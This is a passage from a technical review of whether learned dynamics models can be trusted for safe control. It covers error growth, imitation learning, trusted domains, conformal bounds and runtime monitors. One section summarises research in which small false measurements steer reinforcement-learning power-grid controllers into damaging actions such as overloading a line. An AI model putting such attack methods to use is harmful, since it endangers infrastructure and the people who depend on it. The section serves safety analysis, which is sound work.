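$$e_k \le c\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}) = c\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}$$

For $L = 1$, the sum is simply $kc$. With a one-step error of 1 cm, the limits are:

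| $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 11.6 m |

The one-step error is the same in every row. When $L$ is below 1, each error shrinks at every later step, so the total never exceeds $c/(1-L)$, which is 10 cm here. When $L$ is above 1, errors grow at every step, and the earliest ones eventually make up most of the total. These are upper limits, and real errors may partly cancel. But the limits assume that the one-step error stays below $c$ throughout the plan, which may be false if the planner chose an unfamiliar route.

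Feedback can change $L$. Suppose that a machine's deviation $x$ from its planned path grows by 10% per step unless the controller intervenes:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.1\,x_k + u_k$$

If the controller measures the deviation and applies $u_k = -0.2\,x_k$, the factor becomes 0.9. A model error that pushes the machine 1 cm off course at every step could take it 11.6 m off after 50 steps without this correction, but at most 10 cm with it. Replanning from each new measurement also helps, because the predictions then restart from the true position.

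### Copying an expert

Some learned controllers don't predict the next state at all. They predict what an expert would do and then do it, which is known as imitation learning. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially even in a system that recovers from disturbances by itself. For some such systems, any smooth, deterministic controller learned from the demonstrations alone has an error in use of at least a constant times

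$$1.05^{H} \times \text{the achievable error on the expert's data}$$

over $H$ steps, up to a ceiling. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 11 after 50 steps and 130 after 100.

In a simplified example, a deviation $x$ shrinks by 20% per step without any control, and the control adds either $+u$ or $-u$ to it, depending on the system. An expert who knows the sign applies $u = -0.4x$ in the first system and $u = +0.4x$ in the second, so each step multiplies the deviation by 0.4 instead of 0.8. If a learner copies the wrong expert, each step multiplies it by $0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2$, and the deviation grows. The demonstrations don't reveal the sign if the expert never strayed from the path. Applying no control would be safe, but it would copy the expert badly in the systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed.

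Wrong feedback can be worse than no feedback. In their simulation of such a system, zero or random control inputs led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than all the learned controllers. Among the learned controllers, one that carried out four or eight actions in a row without checking the state did better than one that checked after every action.

The theorem describes the hardest cases, not typical ones. If the learned controller is known to stabilise the real system, its error in use is at most a fixed multiple of its error on the expert's data, however long it runs. Demonstrations that are spread widely enough also prevent the error from growing exponentially, because they show how the expert recovers from deviations. But if the system may be unstable without control, no method that only observes the expert can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

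### Attacks on learned grid controllers

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a controller acts on false measurements. They trained controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The controllers ran simulated power grids with 6 and 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

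The attacker could change each measurement by up to 5% on a normalised scale and see how the controller responded, but did not know the controller's parameters. Unlike Mode and Hoque's attacker, it didn't need to know the future, because it only tried to push the controller's actions away from what they would have been without the attack. The table shows the average penalty for lost energy, overloaded lines and unsafe voltages. PPO and A2C are reinforcement-learning methods, while the model-based controller plans with a simplified version of the grid's physics.

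| Grid and controller | No attack | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses, model-based | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 6 buses, PPO | 0.13 | 3.11 | 5.91 |
| 6 buses, A2C | 0.31 | 0.76 | 3.06 |
| 39 buses, model-based | 1.41 | 1.55 | 2.44 |
| 39 buses, PPO | 2.91 | 1.72 | 15.44 |
| 39 buses, A2C | 1.42 | 2.22 | 8.21 |

On the small grid, both learned controllers did better than the model-based one until an attack altered the measurements. Random noise did about half as much damage to PPO there as the attack did, so ordinary meter errors could have been a serious problem too. Oddly, noise reduced PPO's penalty on the larger grid.

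In one attack on the small grid, false readings alone made the PPO controller charge a battery during peak demand. This overloaded a power line for more than 8 of the 24 hours.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a learned controller that keeps a grid running by switching lines and rearranging connections, a task from the competition Learning to Run a Power Network. Its average reward fell from 202 to 42 under attack, compared with 169 under random noise. The grid ran for an average of 4.9 steps before failing, down from 17.9. These step counts may be unreliable, because some of the published standard deviations are impossible. Under random noise, for example, 200 runs averaging 14.4 steps can't have a standard deviation above about 204, but the paper gives 495. The published spread in rewards, however, is too small to explain the fall in average reward.

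These controllers turn measurements directly into actions without forecasting anything, so the experiment doesn't test a learned dynamics model. It does show that small input errors can cause physical damage in a simulated closed loop.

### Does adversarial training make robots safer?

Adversarial training seems an obvious remedy for such attacks. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tried it on a real wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognised hand gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another turned readings from a laser distance sensor into one of seven movements.

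The researchers trained the second network with a method that guarantees the robot won't drive forward under specified conditions, such as an object within 20 cm. The ordinary network had no such guarantee, and they found a sensor pattern that made it output "forward" with a large object 10 cm away. Yet the ordinary network was the only version that completed all seven test courses. The versions with increasingly strict guarantees completed five, four and none. The two that completed five and four failed while the robot was moving forward, close to the conditions that the guarantee covered.

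A wrongly recognised gesture can start a robot that should be standing still. The gesture network made 2 errors across seven scenarios after ordinary training, 2 after mild adversarial training and 18 after slightly stronger adversarial training, although people can't see even the stronger perturbation. Each test had only seven scenarios, so the exact counts mean little, but accuracy on held-out data also fell, from 98.4% to 92.8% and then 71.9%.

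In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), three of the same researchers and a colleague tested newer training methods, larger networks and other designs in 456 models. The results improved somewhat, but the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The researchers also let driving networks trained on summer and winter roads steer a simulated car in autumn and at night. None of the adversarially trained networks, which had been trained to resist tiny changes in pixels, could handle these conditions.

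Adversarial training worked better for a grid controller. *Data Poisoning* (2024) describes an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which an adversary learned which power lines to disconnect. Training a competition-winning controller against this adversary made it more resilient. It also prepared the controller for realistic failures, since storms disconnect lines too, whereas a pattern of invisible pixel changes is unlikely to occur without an attacker. However, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on a small test grid, found that learned controllers still struggle against an adversary.

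### Why some controllers tolerate poor models

Engineers controlled machines with rough models long before machine learning, and the example with the factor of 1.1 shows why this can work. The correction $u = -0.2x$ is based on an estimate of the control's effect. If the real effect is $b$ times the estimate, the deviation is multiplied by $1.1 - 0.2b$ at each step. It shrinks as long as this factor is between −1 and 1, which is true for any $b$ between 0.5 and 10.5. The machine therefore still returns to its path if the model overstates the control's effect almost twofold or understates it tenfold.

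The tolerance has limits. If the model has the sign wrong, so that $b = -1$, the factor is 1.3 and the correction drives the machine away from its path. If each correction relies on a measurement that is one step old, the upper limit for $b$ falls from 10.5 to 5. An actuator already at full power can't apply a larger correction.

Robust adaptive control extends this idea to models whose errors are unknown or changing. The controller keeps comparing the machine's behaviour with the model's predictions and compensates for the difference. Engineers have flown one such method, L1 adaptive control, on a small-scale NASA model of a transport aircraft and on a Learjet, according to *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025). *L1-DRAC* extends the method and gives a mathematical limit on how far the distribution of a machine's actual states can stray from the distribution the model predicts.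 That limit depends on assumptions about the size and form of the unknown effects, and the flights tested only the earlier method.

Physical margins also help. If feedback keeps a robot within 10 cm of its path, a planner that stays 50 cm away from every wall can use a mediocre model safely. A backup controller can take over when the main one fails, but Wang and colleagues point out that even a correct alarm may come too late for the backup to regain control. The danger also depends on the machine. A delivery robot on a pavement can stop, while a drone that stops its motors falls.

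### When a prediction error leads to unsafe control

The step from forecasting errors to unsafe control therefore holds only under certain conditions:

- The machine has to reach states, or try controls, for which the model is badly wrong. Its own drift may take it there, or a planner may choose a plan because of the error.
- The error has to change the action. If a model underestimates the clearance on both sides of an obstacle by half a metre, the robot may still pick the better side. If the clearances differ by only 5 cm, a much smaller error can reverse the choice.
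- The deviation has to use up the safety margin before feedback corrects it. This is most likely when deviations grow quickly, measurements arrive late or the actuators are at their limits.
- No person, backup controller or mechanical stop intervenes in time.

Neither a large forecasting error nor a small average error shows whether these conditions hold. Investigators need detailed records to tell which condition didn't hold or which part caused an accident. Wang and colleagues note that studies of real systems often lack the predictions, rejected alternatives and executed commands needed to distinguish a model error from a late command or a badly specified goal.

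## Can one say in advance where a learned model can be trusted?

Engineers can say in advance where a learned model can be trusted, but only by making an assumption about its error where nobody has measured it. Knuth and colleagues assume that the error changes gradually between nearby states, and use extra measurements to estimate how fast it changes. This gives them a region in which the error has a known limit, and their planner keeps the robot inside that region. Later methods rest on other assumptions, some much easier to check than others.

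### A limit on the model's error

Write $z$ for a state and a control taken together, $f(z)$ for the state that really follows and $\hat f(z)$ for the model's prediction. At a training example $\bar z$ the true outcome is on record, so anyone can calculate the error there. At a new point $z$, the error can differ from it by at most $L$ times the distance between the two points, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the error $f-\hat f$. By the triangle inequality,

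$$\lVert f(z)-\hat f(z)\rVert \le L\,\lVert z-\bar z\rVert + \lVert f(\bar z)-\hat f(\bar z)\rVert$$

To cover a whole region, let $b$ be the greatest distance from any point in it to the nearest training example, and $e$ the largest training error in it. The model's error is then at most

$$\epsilon = L\,b + e$$

everywhere in the region. (In this section ε is this error limit and has nothing to do with an attacker's budget.)

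Knuth and colleagues illustrate the formula with a straight line fitted to a curve between −1 and 2. The constant is 0.1919, the largest gap to a training point is 0.3633 and the largest training error is 0.1161, so the limit on the error is $0.1919 \times 0.3633 + 0.1161 \approx 0.186$. More data would shrink only the first term, about 0.07, because the rest comes from fitting a straight line to a curve.

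This limit can be much tighter than one based on the sum of the model's and the real system's Lipschitz constants. For example, if a unit of control moves a robot by 1 m and the model predicts 0.9 m, the two constants add to 1.9, but the error grows by only 0.1 m per unit. However, calculating $L$ requires measurements of the real system.

### Estimating the constant from sampled slopes

The researchers draw pairs of random points from the region and divide the change in error by the distance between the points. They keep the steepest slope from each batch of pairs. These maxima will usually fall short of the true maximum, so the researchers extrapolate with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in samples. As batches grow, the distribution of their maxima, suitably rescaled, can approach only a few shapes. One of these, the reverse Weibull distribution, has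 a finite upper end. The researchers fit it to the batch maxima, take its upper end as the estimate of $L$, and add a margin so that the result is high enough with a chosen probability of 97.5%. For a simulated four-rotor drone, the estimate was 0.205 and the margin 0.011.

They also check whether the fitted curve matches the sampled maxima. All the fits passed easily, but a pass means only that there is no clear mismatch in the samples. As with the household forecasts, the samples can miss a narrow spike in the error. The curve would then still fit well, but the estimate of $L$ would be far too low.

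### Staying inside the trusted domain

The trusted domain consists of balls of radius $r$ around the training examples, leaving out examples on which the model did unusually badly. A larger radius gives the planner more room but also raises the limit on the error, so the procedure increases $r$ until it exceeds ε. No point in the domain is further than $r$ from an example, so ε is at most $Lr+e$, and it is enough that

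$$r > \frac{e}{1-L}$$

This works only if $L$ is below 1. Otherwise the possible error grows at least as fast as the radius, and the procedure reports failure.

The planner then checks whether each planned state and control lie within $r-\epsilon$ of some training example. If they do, a deviation of up to ε can't take the robot out of the domain. If $L=0.2$, $e=0.1$ and $r=0.3$, ε is at most 0.16, so each planned state and control must lie within 0.14 of a training example.

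To find a route, the planner grows a tree of states from the starting point by trying random controls and predicting where they lead. It discards any branch that fails this test or comes within ε of an obstacle.

### Returning to the plan in one step

To stop errors from accumulating over a long plan, Knuth and colleagues correct the robot's position at every step. Their model has the form

$$\hat f(x,u) = a(x) + B(x)\,u$$

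which means that the control enters linearly. If the robot is at $\tilde x_k$ instead of the planned $x_k$, the controller solves a linear equation for the control $\tilde u_k$ that should still take it to the next planned state:

$$a(\tilde x_k) + B(\tilde x_k)\,\tilde u_k = x_{k+1}$$

The model is wrong by at most ε, so the robot arrives within ε of $x_{k+1}$. The same argument applies to every later step, so the deviation stays within ε however long the plan is.

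Suppose the model is $\hat f(x,u) = x + 0.5u$ and the plan goes from 1.0 to 1.5 with a control of 1. If the robot is actually at 1.1, a control of 0.8 should bring it to 1.5. If the model's error is at most 0.1, the robot ends up between 1.4 and 1.6. From 0.9 it would need a control of 1.2, which is impossible if the motors can deliver only 1. The planner therefore also rejects steps that leave too little spare control for the correction.

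The equation has a solution for every deviation only if the machine has at least as many independent controls as state variables. A robot arm that takes a velocity command for each joint meets this condition if its state is just the joint angles, but a car doesn't, because it can't slide sideways back to its path.

### Three simulated tests

The researchers compared their planner with an ordinary one that used learned dynamics but ignored the domain and the feedback condition. The table gives the largest deviation from the plan in each run, averaged over many runs. "Feedback" means the one-step correction.

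| System | Error limit ε | Trusted domain, feedback | Trusted domain, no feedback | Ordinary planner, feedback | Ordinary planner, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 0.215 | 0.099 | 12.84 | 8.746 | 10.39 |
| Quadrotor | 0.134 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 10.59 | 4.289 |
| Robot arm | 0.111 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.076 |

With both the domain and feedback, every run on every system stayed within the limit. On the 2D system, neither was enough alone. Without feedback, the robot drifted out of the domain and diverged, ending up further from its plan on average than it did with the ordinary planner.

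Feedback increased the ordinary planner's average error on the quadrotor and the arm, because outside the training data the correction is computed from a wrong model. The arm's average error was only 0.090, but the worst of the 25 runs deviated by 1.265. On the other two systems, the ordinary planner's errors are so large that their exact size means little, since the error in a diverging simulation grows the longer it runs.

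In tests with obstacles, the quadrotor completed 500 different plans and the arm completed 20, all without a collision. The arm's largest deviation was 0.107, against a limit of 0.111, so a slight underestimate of $L$ could have invalidated the guarantee for the arm. The arm's collision check was also incomplete, because it tested only a random sample of arm positions near the plan.

### How strong is the guarantee?

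The method estimates three constants, one for the error and one for each part of the model. If each estimate is high enough with probability 0.975, and the estimates use independent samples, all three are high enough with probability $0.975^3 \approx 0.93$. When all three are high enough, every plan is safe for as long as the robot runs. The remaining 7% is the chance that at least one estimate is too low and no plan has a guarantee, not the share of runs that end in a crash.

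A 7% chance of having no guarantee sounds unacceptable for a drone above a street. Choosing a probability of 0.9999 for each constant would reduce that chance to 0.03% and raise the quadrotor's $L$ only from about 0.216 to 0.226. However, these probabilities are exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. With finite batches, the chance of an underestimate could be higher by an unknown amount.

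The method also needs independent random samples from the domain, taken on the real system. A simulator can start a drone at any tilt and position, but an engineer can't safely do that with a real drone next to a wall. The engineer therefore has to collect data in a region before showing that the model is reliable there, possibly with a machine that isn't yet safe to operate in that region.

Covering the domain also takes a lot of data. The simulated quadrotor had six state variables and six controls, and the researchers trained its model on nine million examples. A regular grid of that many points over these 12 variables would have fewer than four values for each variable. Halving the spacing would take 4,096 times as many points.

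Finally, the real system must be deterministic and stay the same. If noise gives two measurements with identical inputs different outcomes, the slope between them is infinite. If someone later attaches a heavy parcel to the drone, the estimated constants still describe the drone without the parcel.

### Machines with fewer controls than states

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, removed the requirement that a system have as many controls as states. Their controller steadily reduces any deviation from the plan instead of eliminating it in one step. They prove this with a contraction metric, a measure under which the distance between neighbouring paths shrinks exponentially over time (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*). A model error of limited size can then cause only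 a limited deviation.

In simplified form, let $\eta$ be the deviation, $\lambda$ the rate at which the controller reduces it, and $d$ the model error on the planned path. As the robot strays, it may reach places where the model is worse by up to $L\eta$, so

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} \le -\lambda\eta + L\eta + d$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $L$, the deviation settles at no more than $d/(\lambda-L)$. For $\lambda=2$, $L=0.5$ and $d=0.1$ m per second, this bound is about 7 cm. If $L$ is larger than $\lambda$, the bound grows for as long as the robot moves.

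In the full formula, $L$ is multiplied by factors that depend on the metric and the feedback. For a simulated quadrotor with six states and two controls, the published constants give a $\lambda$ of 0.09 and an error term of about 0.15. Because the error term is larger than $\lambda$, the guaranteed corridor around the plan widens with time, and a long enough plan will no longer fit inside the trusted domain.

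These researchers also tested the domain and the error limit separately, unlike in the 2020 comparison. The table shows how many runs exceeded the deviation limit that the planner had calculated for them. The rope had 22 state variables, and the robot controlled only the velocity of one end.

| Planner | Car, 50 runs | Quadrotor, 65 runs | Rope, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0 | 0 | 0 |
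| Inside the domain, assuming the average training error | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Inside the domain, assuming the largest training error | 0, but no plan in 19 | No plan in any run | 6 |
| Free to leave the domain, assuming the largest training error | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Free to leave the domain, error limit grows with distance | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The fourth planner treated the largest training error as the largest possible error, and on the car it nearly always broke its limit. The last planner allowed for distance from the data, but it estimated $L$ inside the domain, and that estimate was too low outside it. So the formula can't safely extend the domain beyond the region where someone has sampled the error.

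The method still assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that the training data contain no noise, and that some controller can stabilise the real machine throughout the domain. Planning took between one and nine minutes on average, which is acceptable in a mapped warehouse but too slow to avoid a pedestrian.

### Noise and real robots

The 2020 method fails on real machines because they are noisy. If a gust of wind makes two controls only 0.001 apart lead to outcomes 0.1 apart, the slope is 100. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, applied the earlier estimate of $L$ to data from one noisy simulation and two real robots. Each time, the fitted distribution had no upper end, so the error limit was infinite and no plan was possible.

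They replaced the Lipschitz constant of the error with a second neural network that learns how large the error and noise can be at each state and control. They then used extreme value theory to estimate how far this network might underestimate them, and added that amount to its output everywhere. The noise must have a finite maximum, at least in the trusted domain. The method estimates five quantities with 99% confidence each, so the whole guarantee holds with about 95% confidence.

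A real CrazyFlie, a small drone, flew 20 plans three times each and stayed within its calculated limits every time. The ordinary planner's flights all ended early because the drone strayed too far. Sixty flights without a violation are encouraging, but even if they were all independent, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 5%.

The other robot was a wheeled Clearpath Jackal on a floor with a patch of rough terrain. The second network predicted larger errors on the patch, and the planner never sent the robot over it. A version that planned similar paths but ignored the width of the corridor around them hit a barrel in 40% of its runs, while the full method had no collisions.

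The robot avoided the rough patch because the researchers had already collected 11,000 examples there, from which the network had learned that this patch was noisy. The network could not recognise bad ground in general, and on a surface missing from the data its estimate could have been far too low.

### Sets that allow for the worst error

Another approach is to estimate error from the disagreement between models. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, trained five neural networks on the same data and used their average as the model. They assumed that, at each state, each part of the model was wrong by at most three standard deviations of the networks' outputs.

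They then calculated the states from which a controller can avoid failure even if the error at every moment is the worst those limits allow. This is a form of reachability analysis, which works out which states a system can reach. The calculation covers all allowed errors, so nobody has to test them one by one.

In a simulation with 300 training examples, the task was to keep a pendulum within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. Every state the method classed as safe was safe. When the researchers ignored the disagreement and used only the average, they classed some unsafe states as safe.

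They also drove a small robot, a TurtleBot carrying a load, inside a rectangle. The controller based on the average alone left the rectangle from both of its starting points, while the one that allowed for disagreement stayed inside from two others nearby. Because the starting points differed, the test mainly shows that the cautious method chose better ones, and is weaker evidence about which controller steers better.

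The guarantee depends on the real error staying within three standard deviations everywhere, including at states missing from the data. Suppose the five networks predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. The limit is about 0.19 either way, so the guarantee fails if the true value is 2.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their limits might not match the real errors. The method also requires too much computation for systems with many state variables.

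### Limits calibrated on held-out data

Conformal prediction replaces the arbitrary factor of three with a measured one. An engineer collects, say, 99 errors on data left out of training, sorts them, and takes the 95th smallest as the limit. If the next case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error will exceed the limit with a probability of at most 5%, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

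A single error limit for all states can be too large to be useful. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the pendulum, the limit was so large that no state counted as safe. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) therefore uses a learned estimate of how the error varies with state and control, and calibrates the estimate's overall size on held-out data. The planner must also stay in a region that contains most of the calibration data, much like a trusted domain.

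Planning many steps ahead also requires a bound on the combined risk. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) derives a limit for each step from calibration data, assuming that the starting states are drawn independently from one distribution. The simplest way to combine the steps is to add their failure probabilities, so 50 steps with a 0.1% risk each have a total risk of at most 5%. The paper also uses a less conservative method that calibrates the whole sequence at once. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) extends the idea to whole planning problems, each with a goal to reach and obstacles to avoid.

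Calibration alone doesn't show how reliable a model is in regions that the held-out data don't cover. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) criticises an earlier conformal planner on these grounds, and also objects that trusted domains require "dense data coverage". Its own planner is allowed to leave the region covered by the training data, and steers towards places where a learned estimate of the error is low. This could make robots much more useful, but the estimate has to be right, after calibration, in places that were absent from the training data.

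### Assuming limits on the physics

L1-DRAC, the adaptive control method of Gahlawat and colleagues, needs no training data for its guarantee. It treats everything a known model of the machine leaves out as an unknown force and cancels the part the actuators can counteract.

In return, the engineer has to know several constants that hold at every state, however far from normal operation:

- The unknown force may grow with the state, but no faster than in proportion to it, and the engineer must know the factor.
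- The force must also have a known Lipschitz constant.
- The strength of the unknown noise may grow too, but more slowly and within a known limit.
- Without noise, the known model must pull neighbouring paths together at a known rate $\lambda$. This rate has to exceed a constant that measures how strongly the unknown force acts in directions that the actuators can't reach.

These assumptions can be reasonable when the numbers come from known physics. For example, an aircraft engineer may know the strongest plausible gust and how lift changes with speed. The assumptions are much harder to defend for a rope dragged across a table or a car on ice, where engineers use learned models because they don't know the forces.

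The guarantee limits the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability would have to move to turn the predicted distribution of states into the actual one. Suppose the distance of order 2, which averages squared movements, is at most 0.1 m, and the predicted states always stay at least 0.5 m from every wall. The probability that the machine is touching a wall at a given moment is then at most $(0.1/0.5)^2$, or 4%. The probability that it touches one at some point during a long flight could be higher.

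Physical laws can also be built into the learned model. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes models that conserve energy by construction and others whose predictions can't grow without limit. Conservation of energy also holds outside the training data, so building it in rules out some absurd predictions there. But a model can conserve energy exactly and still have learned the wrong formula for energy. Forcing predictions to stay stable is also risky if the real machine becomes unstable under conditions missing from the training data.

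### What formal verification can prove

A network verifier is a program that checks whether a statement holds for every input in a stated range, even though there are infinitely many. It either proves the statement or returns an input that makes it false. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of checking whether a tiny network's output stays below 25 for all non-negative inputs. The verifier finds the input (1, 3), which gives an output of 26. A sound verifier can't miss such a case, as a test on random inputs could.

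Formal verification proves properties of the network, not of the machine it models. A verifier can show that a dynamics model never predicts a speed above 10 m/s. To show that the prediction is right, it would need a formula for the true speed, and engineers who had that formula wouldn't need to learn the model.

Amir and colleagues get around this by comparing networks with each other. They train several for the same task and use the verifier to find the largest disagreement between each pair over the whole input range, including the part without training data. Each query halves the interval in which the largest disagreement can lie, so if it could be anything up to 10, ten queries find it to within 0.01. They then remove the quarter of the networks that disagree most with the rest, and repeat.

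The remaining networks generalised well beyond their training data on three control tasks and on simple arithmetic. In one of the control tasks, a controller trained only on artificial examples managed internet traffic. The method also did better than a gradient-based search for disagreements, which can miss the worst case.

Its central assumption is that networks agree when they are right and make different mistakes when they are wrong. This assumption fits the underspecified models that D'Amour and colleagues studied, but it fails when shared training data lead every network to the same mistake. If none of the recorded drives took place on ice, all the networks may predict that the brakes will work as usual, and the verifier will confirm that they agree.

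## Can a system notice in operation that its model no longer applies?

A system can only partly notice this. A monitoring program can detect that an input is unlike the training data and, once it has the outcomes, that recent predictions were wrong. Input checks work immediately, but they miss changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, like the one on the first day of the French lockdown, and they raise alarms about harmless new conditions. Error checks can catch any change that makes predictions worse, but only after some predictions have failed. That can take a day for a day-ahead demand forecast, but only a fraction of a second for a robot that measures the result of its last action.

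### Distance from the training data

The most direct check measures how far a new input lies from the nearest training example. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, turned this distance into a reliability score:

$$R = e^{-2D}$$

$D$ is the distance after dividing each quantity by a chosen scale. The score is 1 at a training example and falls to 0.5, the lowest accepted value, at a distance of about 0.35.

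They tested the score on a neural network that estimates the temperature at the centre of a nuclear reactor's fuel during simulated failures of a coolant pump. An estimate counted as right if it was within 10 °C. They chose a poor network so that there would be many errors to detect.

| | Familiar pump failures | More severe failures, absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimates rejected | 4,084 of 4,719 (87%) | 3,487 of 3,887 (90%) |
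| Right estimates rejected | 931 of 14,756 (6%) | 3,783 of 10,648 (36%) |

The check caught nearly nine in ten wrong estimates in both cases, but in the severe failures it also rejected more than a third of the right ones, because the network often extrapolated correctly.

This test involved only three quantities. A household forecast has 98 inputs, and with that many, even ordinary windows tend to lie far apart, so distance distinguishes unusual windows from ordinary ones less clearly. A check that scales each quantity separately can also miss an unusual combination, such as current rising slightly while power falls.

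### Disagreement and prediction error

Disagreement between several models can also serve as a warning, though not of mistakes they all share. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) suggests that a simpler check can do better. Five networks learned to predict the movement of a small robotic pusher from its position and the position it was told to reach. The test used 700 recorded sequences of 3.2 seconds and 5,250 altered ones. When an altered sequence was paired with an unaltered one, the networks disagreed more on the altered sequence in 83% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The gap between their average prediction and the position in the sequence was larger for the altered sequence in 98% of pairs.

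The test favoured the second score, because every alteration changed either the positions or the commands but not both, which creates the mismatch that this score measures. Taking the largest of several scores gave 96%, so adding checks to an alarm can make it slightly worse.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder usually reconstructs inputs poorly when they are unlike its training data. *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2022) used this to monitor a simulated emergency-braking system. The system used a network to estimate the distance to an obstacle from camera images. The network was trained only on scenes with little or no rain, and in heavier rain its estimates could be wrong by more than 15 m. The monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs with heavier rain and in none of the 50 runs with little or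 no rain.

The monitor did worse when the researchers removed all training images taken between 15 and 45 m from the obstacle. The network failed to estimate those distances accurately, but the monitor missed this in 11 to 13 of 50 runs, depending on its settings. A car 30 m away looks much like a car 12 m away, only smaller, so the autoencoder could probably rebuild the image fairly well. Giving more weight to the parts of the image that influenced the distance estimate cut the misses to two or three, but raised false alarms from none to three or four in 50 familiar runs.

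The monitor accumulates evidence over successive images rather than reacting to a single odd one. This prevents many false alarms but makes the monitor slower to respond. If each image adds 10 points and the alarm sounds above 40, it takes five images. At 20 images a second, that is a quarter of a second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 5 m.

### A forecasting test on share prices

A monitor can also compare a whole batch of recent data with the training data. SafeML is a method of this kind, first developed for classifiers. Akram, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *StaDRe and StaDRo*, extended it to time series and tested it on share prices, including Google's. They used the Wasserstein distance, which for a single series is the area between two cumulative curves:

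$$W = \int |F(x) - G(x)|\,dx$$

$F(x)$ is the share of training prices at or below $x$, and $G(x)$ is the share of recent prices at or below $x$. If every price rises by $500, the distance is $500.

The researchers divided the later Google prices into 11 blocks of 70 trading days. From the first block to the last, the distance rose from 635 to 2,431 and the RMSE of the next-day forecast from about 25 to 1,287. They set the largest acceptable RMSE at 500 and used a fitted curve to find the corresponding distance. The monitor flagged all three blocks with an RMSE above 500 and none of the other eight. For JP Morgan, with an RMSE limit of 8.5, it flagged all three blocks above the limit and none of the other ten.

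That perfect score came from a test that was too easy. Akram and colleagues fitted the curve to the same blocks they then judged, and they left out shares whose prices had not shifted, which would have best shown whether the monitor raises false alarms. The monitor is also slow. If it waits for a full block, it can take more than three months to raise an alarm.

The JP Morgan figures show a more worrying failure. Between two successive blocks, the RMSE more than doubled, from 3.28 to 7.16, while the distance from the training data fell from 79 to 67. Judging by its place in the record, the second block probably includes the market crash of early 2020. The share price had risen above most of its training values, and the crash brought it back among them. The table doesn't count this as a miss because the error stayed below the chosen limit.

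### A control test with a robot arm

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested whether alarms come early enough to prevent an accident. A simulated robot arm had learned to pick up a box and move it to a target, and succeeded in 99 of 100 trials. The researchers then changed the task in five ways and counted the trials in which the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. They replayed each of these trials repeatedly, stopping the arm earlier each time, until they found the last moment when stopping it prevented the fall.

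The table shows results for the monitor that did best on average. This monitor compares each measured state with the prediction of a learned dynamics model. The researchers set its threshold so that 99% of time steps in the familiar task would raise no alarm.

| Change | Dangerous falls in 100 trials | Preventable by stopping | Average warning needed (steps) | Falls with a timely alarm | Other trials with an alarm |
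|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as wide, long and high | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 29% | 100% |

At these rates, the alarm came in time for 122 of the 198 falls. For another 47, stopping the arm would not have helped at any point. Most of these involved the moving box, which presumably slid off the table by itself. The alarms in the other trials had a basis, because the task had changed, but stopping the arm would not have prevented an accident.

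At the simulator's usual rate of 25 steps a second, the average warning needed was between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to step in.

Haider and colleagues also tested a distance check. It gave a timely alarm for 92% of the falls near the table's edge but only 10% of those with the heavy box, whose weight doesn't affect the measured positions until the arm tries to lift it. All three of their monitors looked equally good by a standard measure that ignores timing, because each scored a time step from a changed task higher than a familiar one in about 90% of pairs. But averaged over the five changes, they gave a timely alarm for only 52% to 65% of the falls.

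### How past errors set the next interval

Conformal prediction can also set the width of the error band around each new forecast. Suppose that a model's last nine forecasts of a town's electricity demand missed by these amounts, in MW and sorted by size:

$$10,\ 12,\ 15,\ 18,\ 20,\ 25,\ 30,\ 40,\ 70$$

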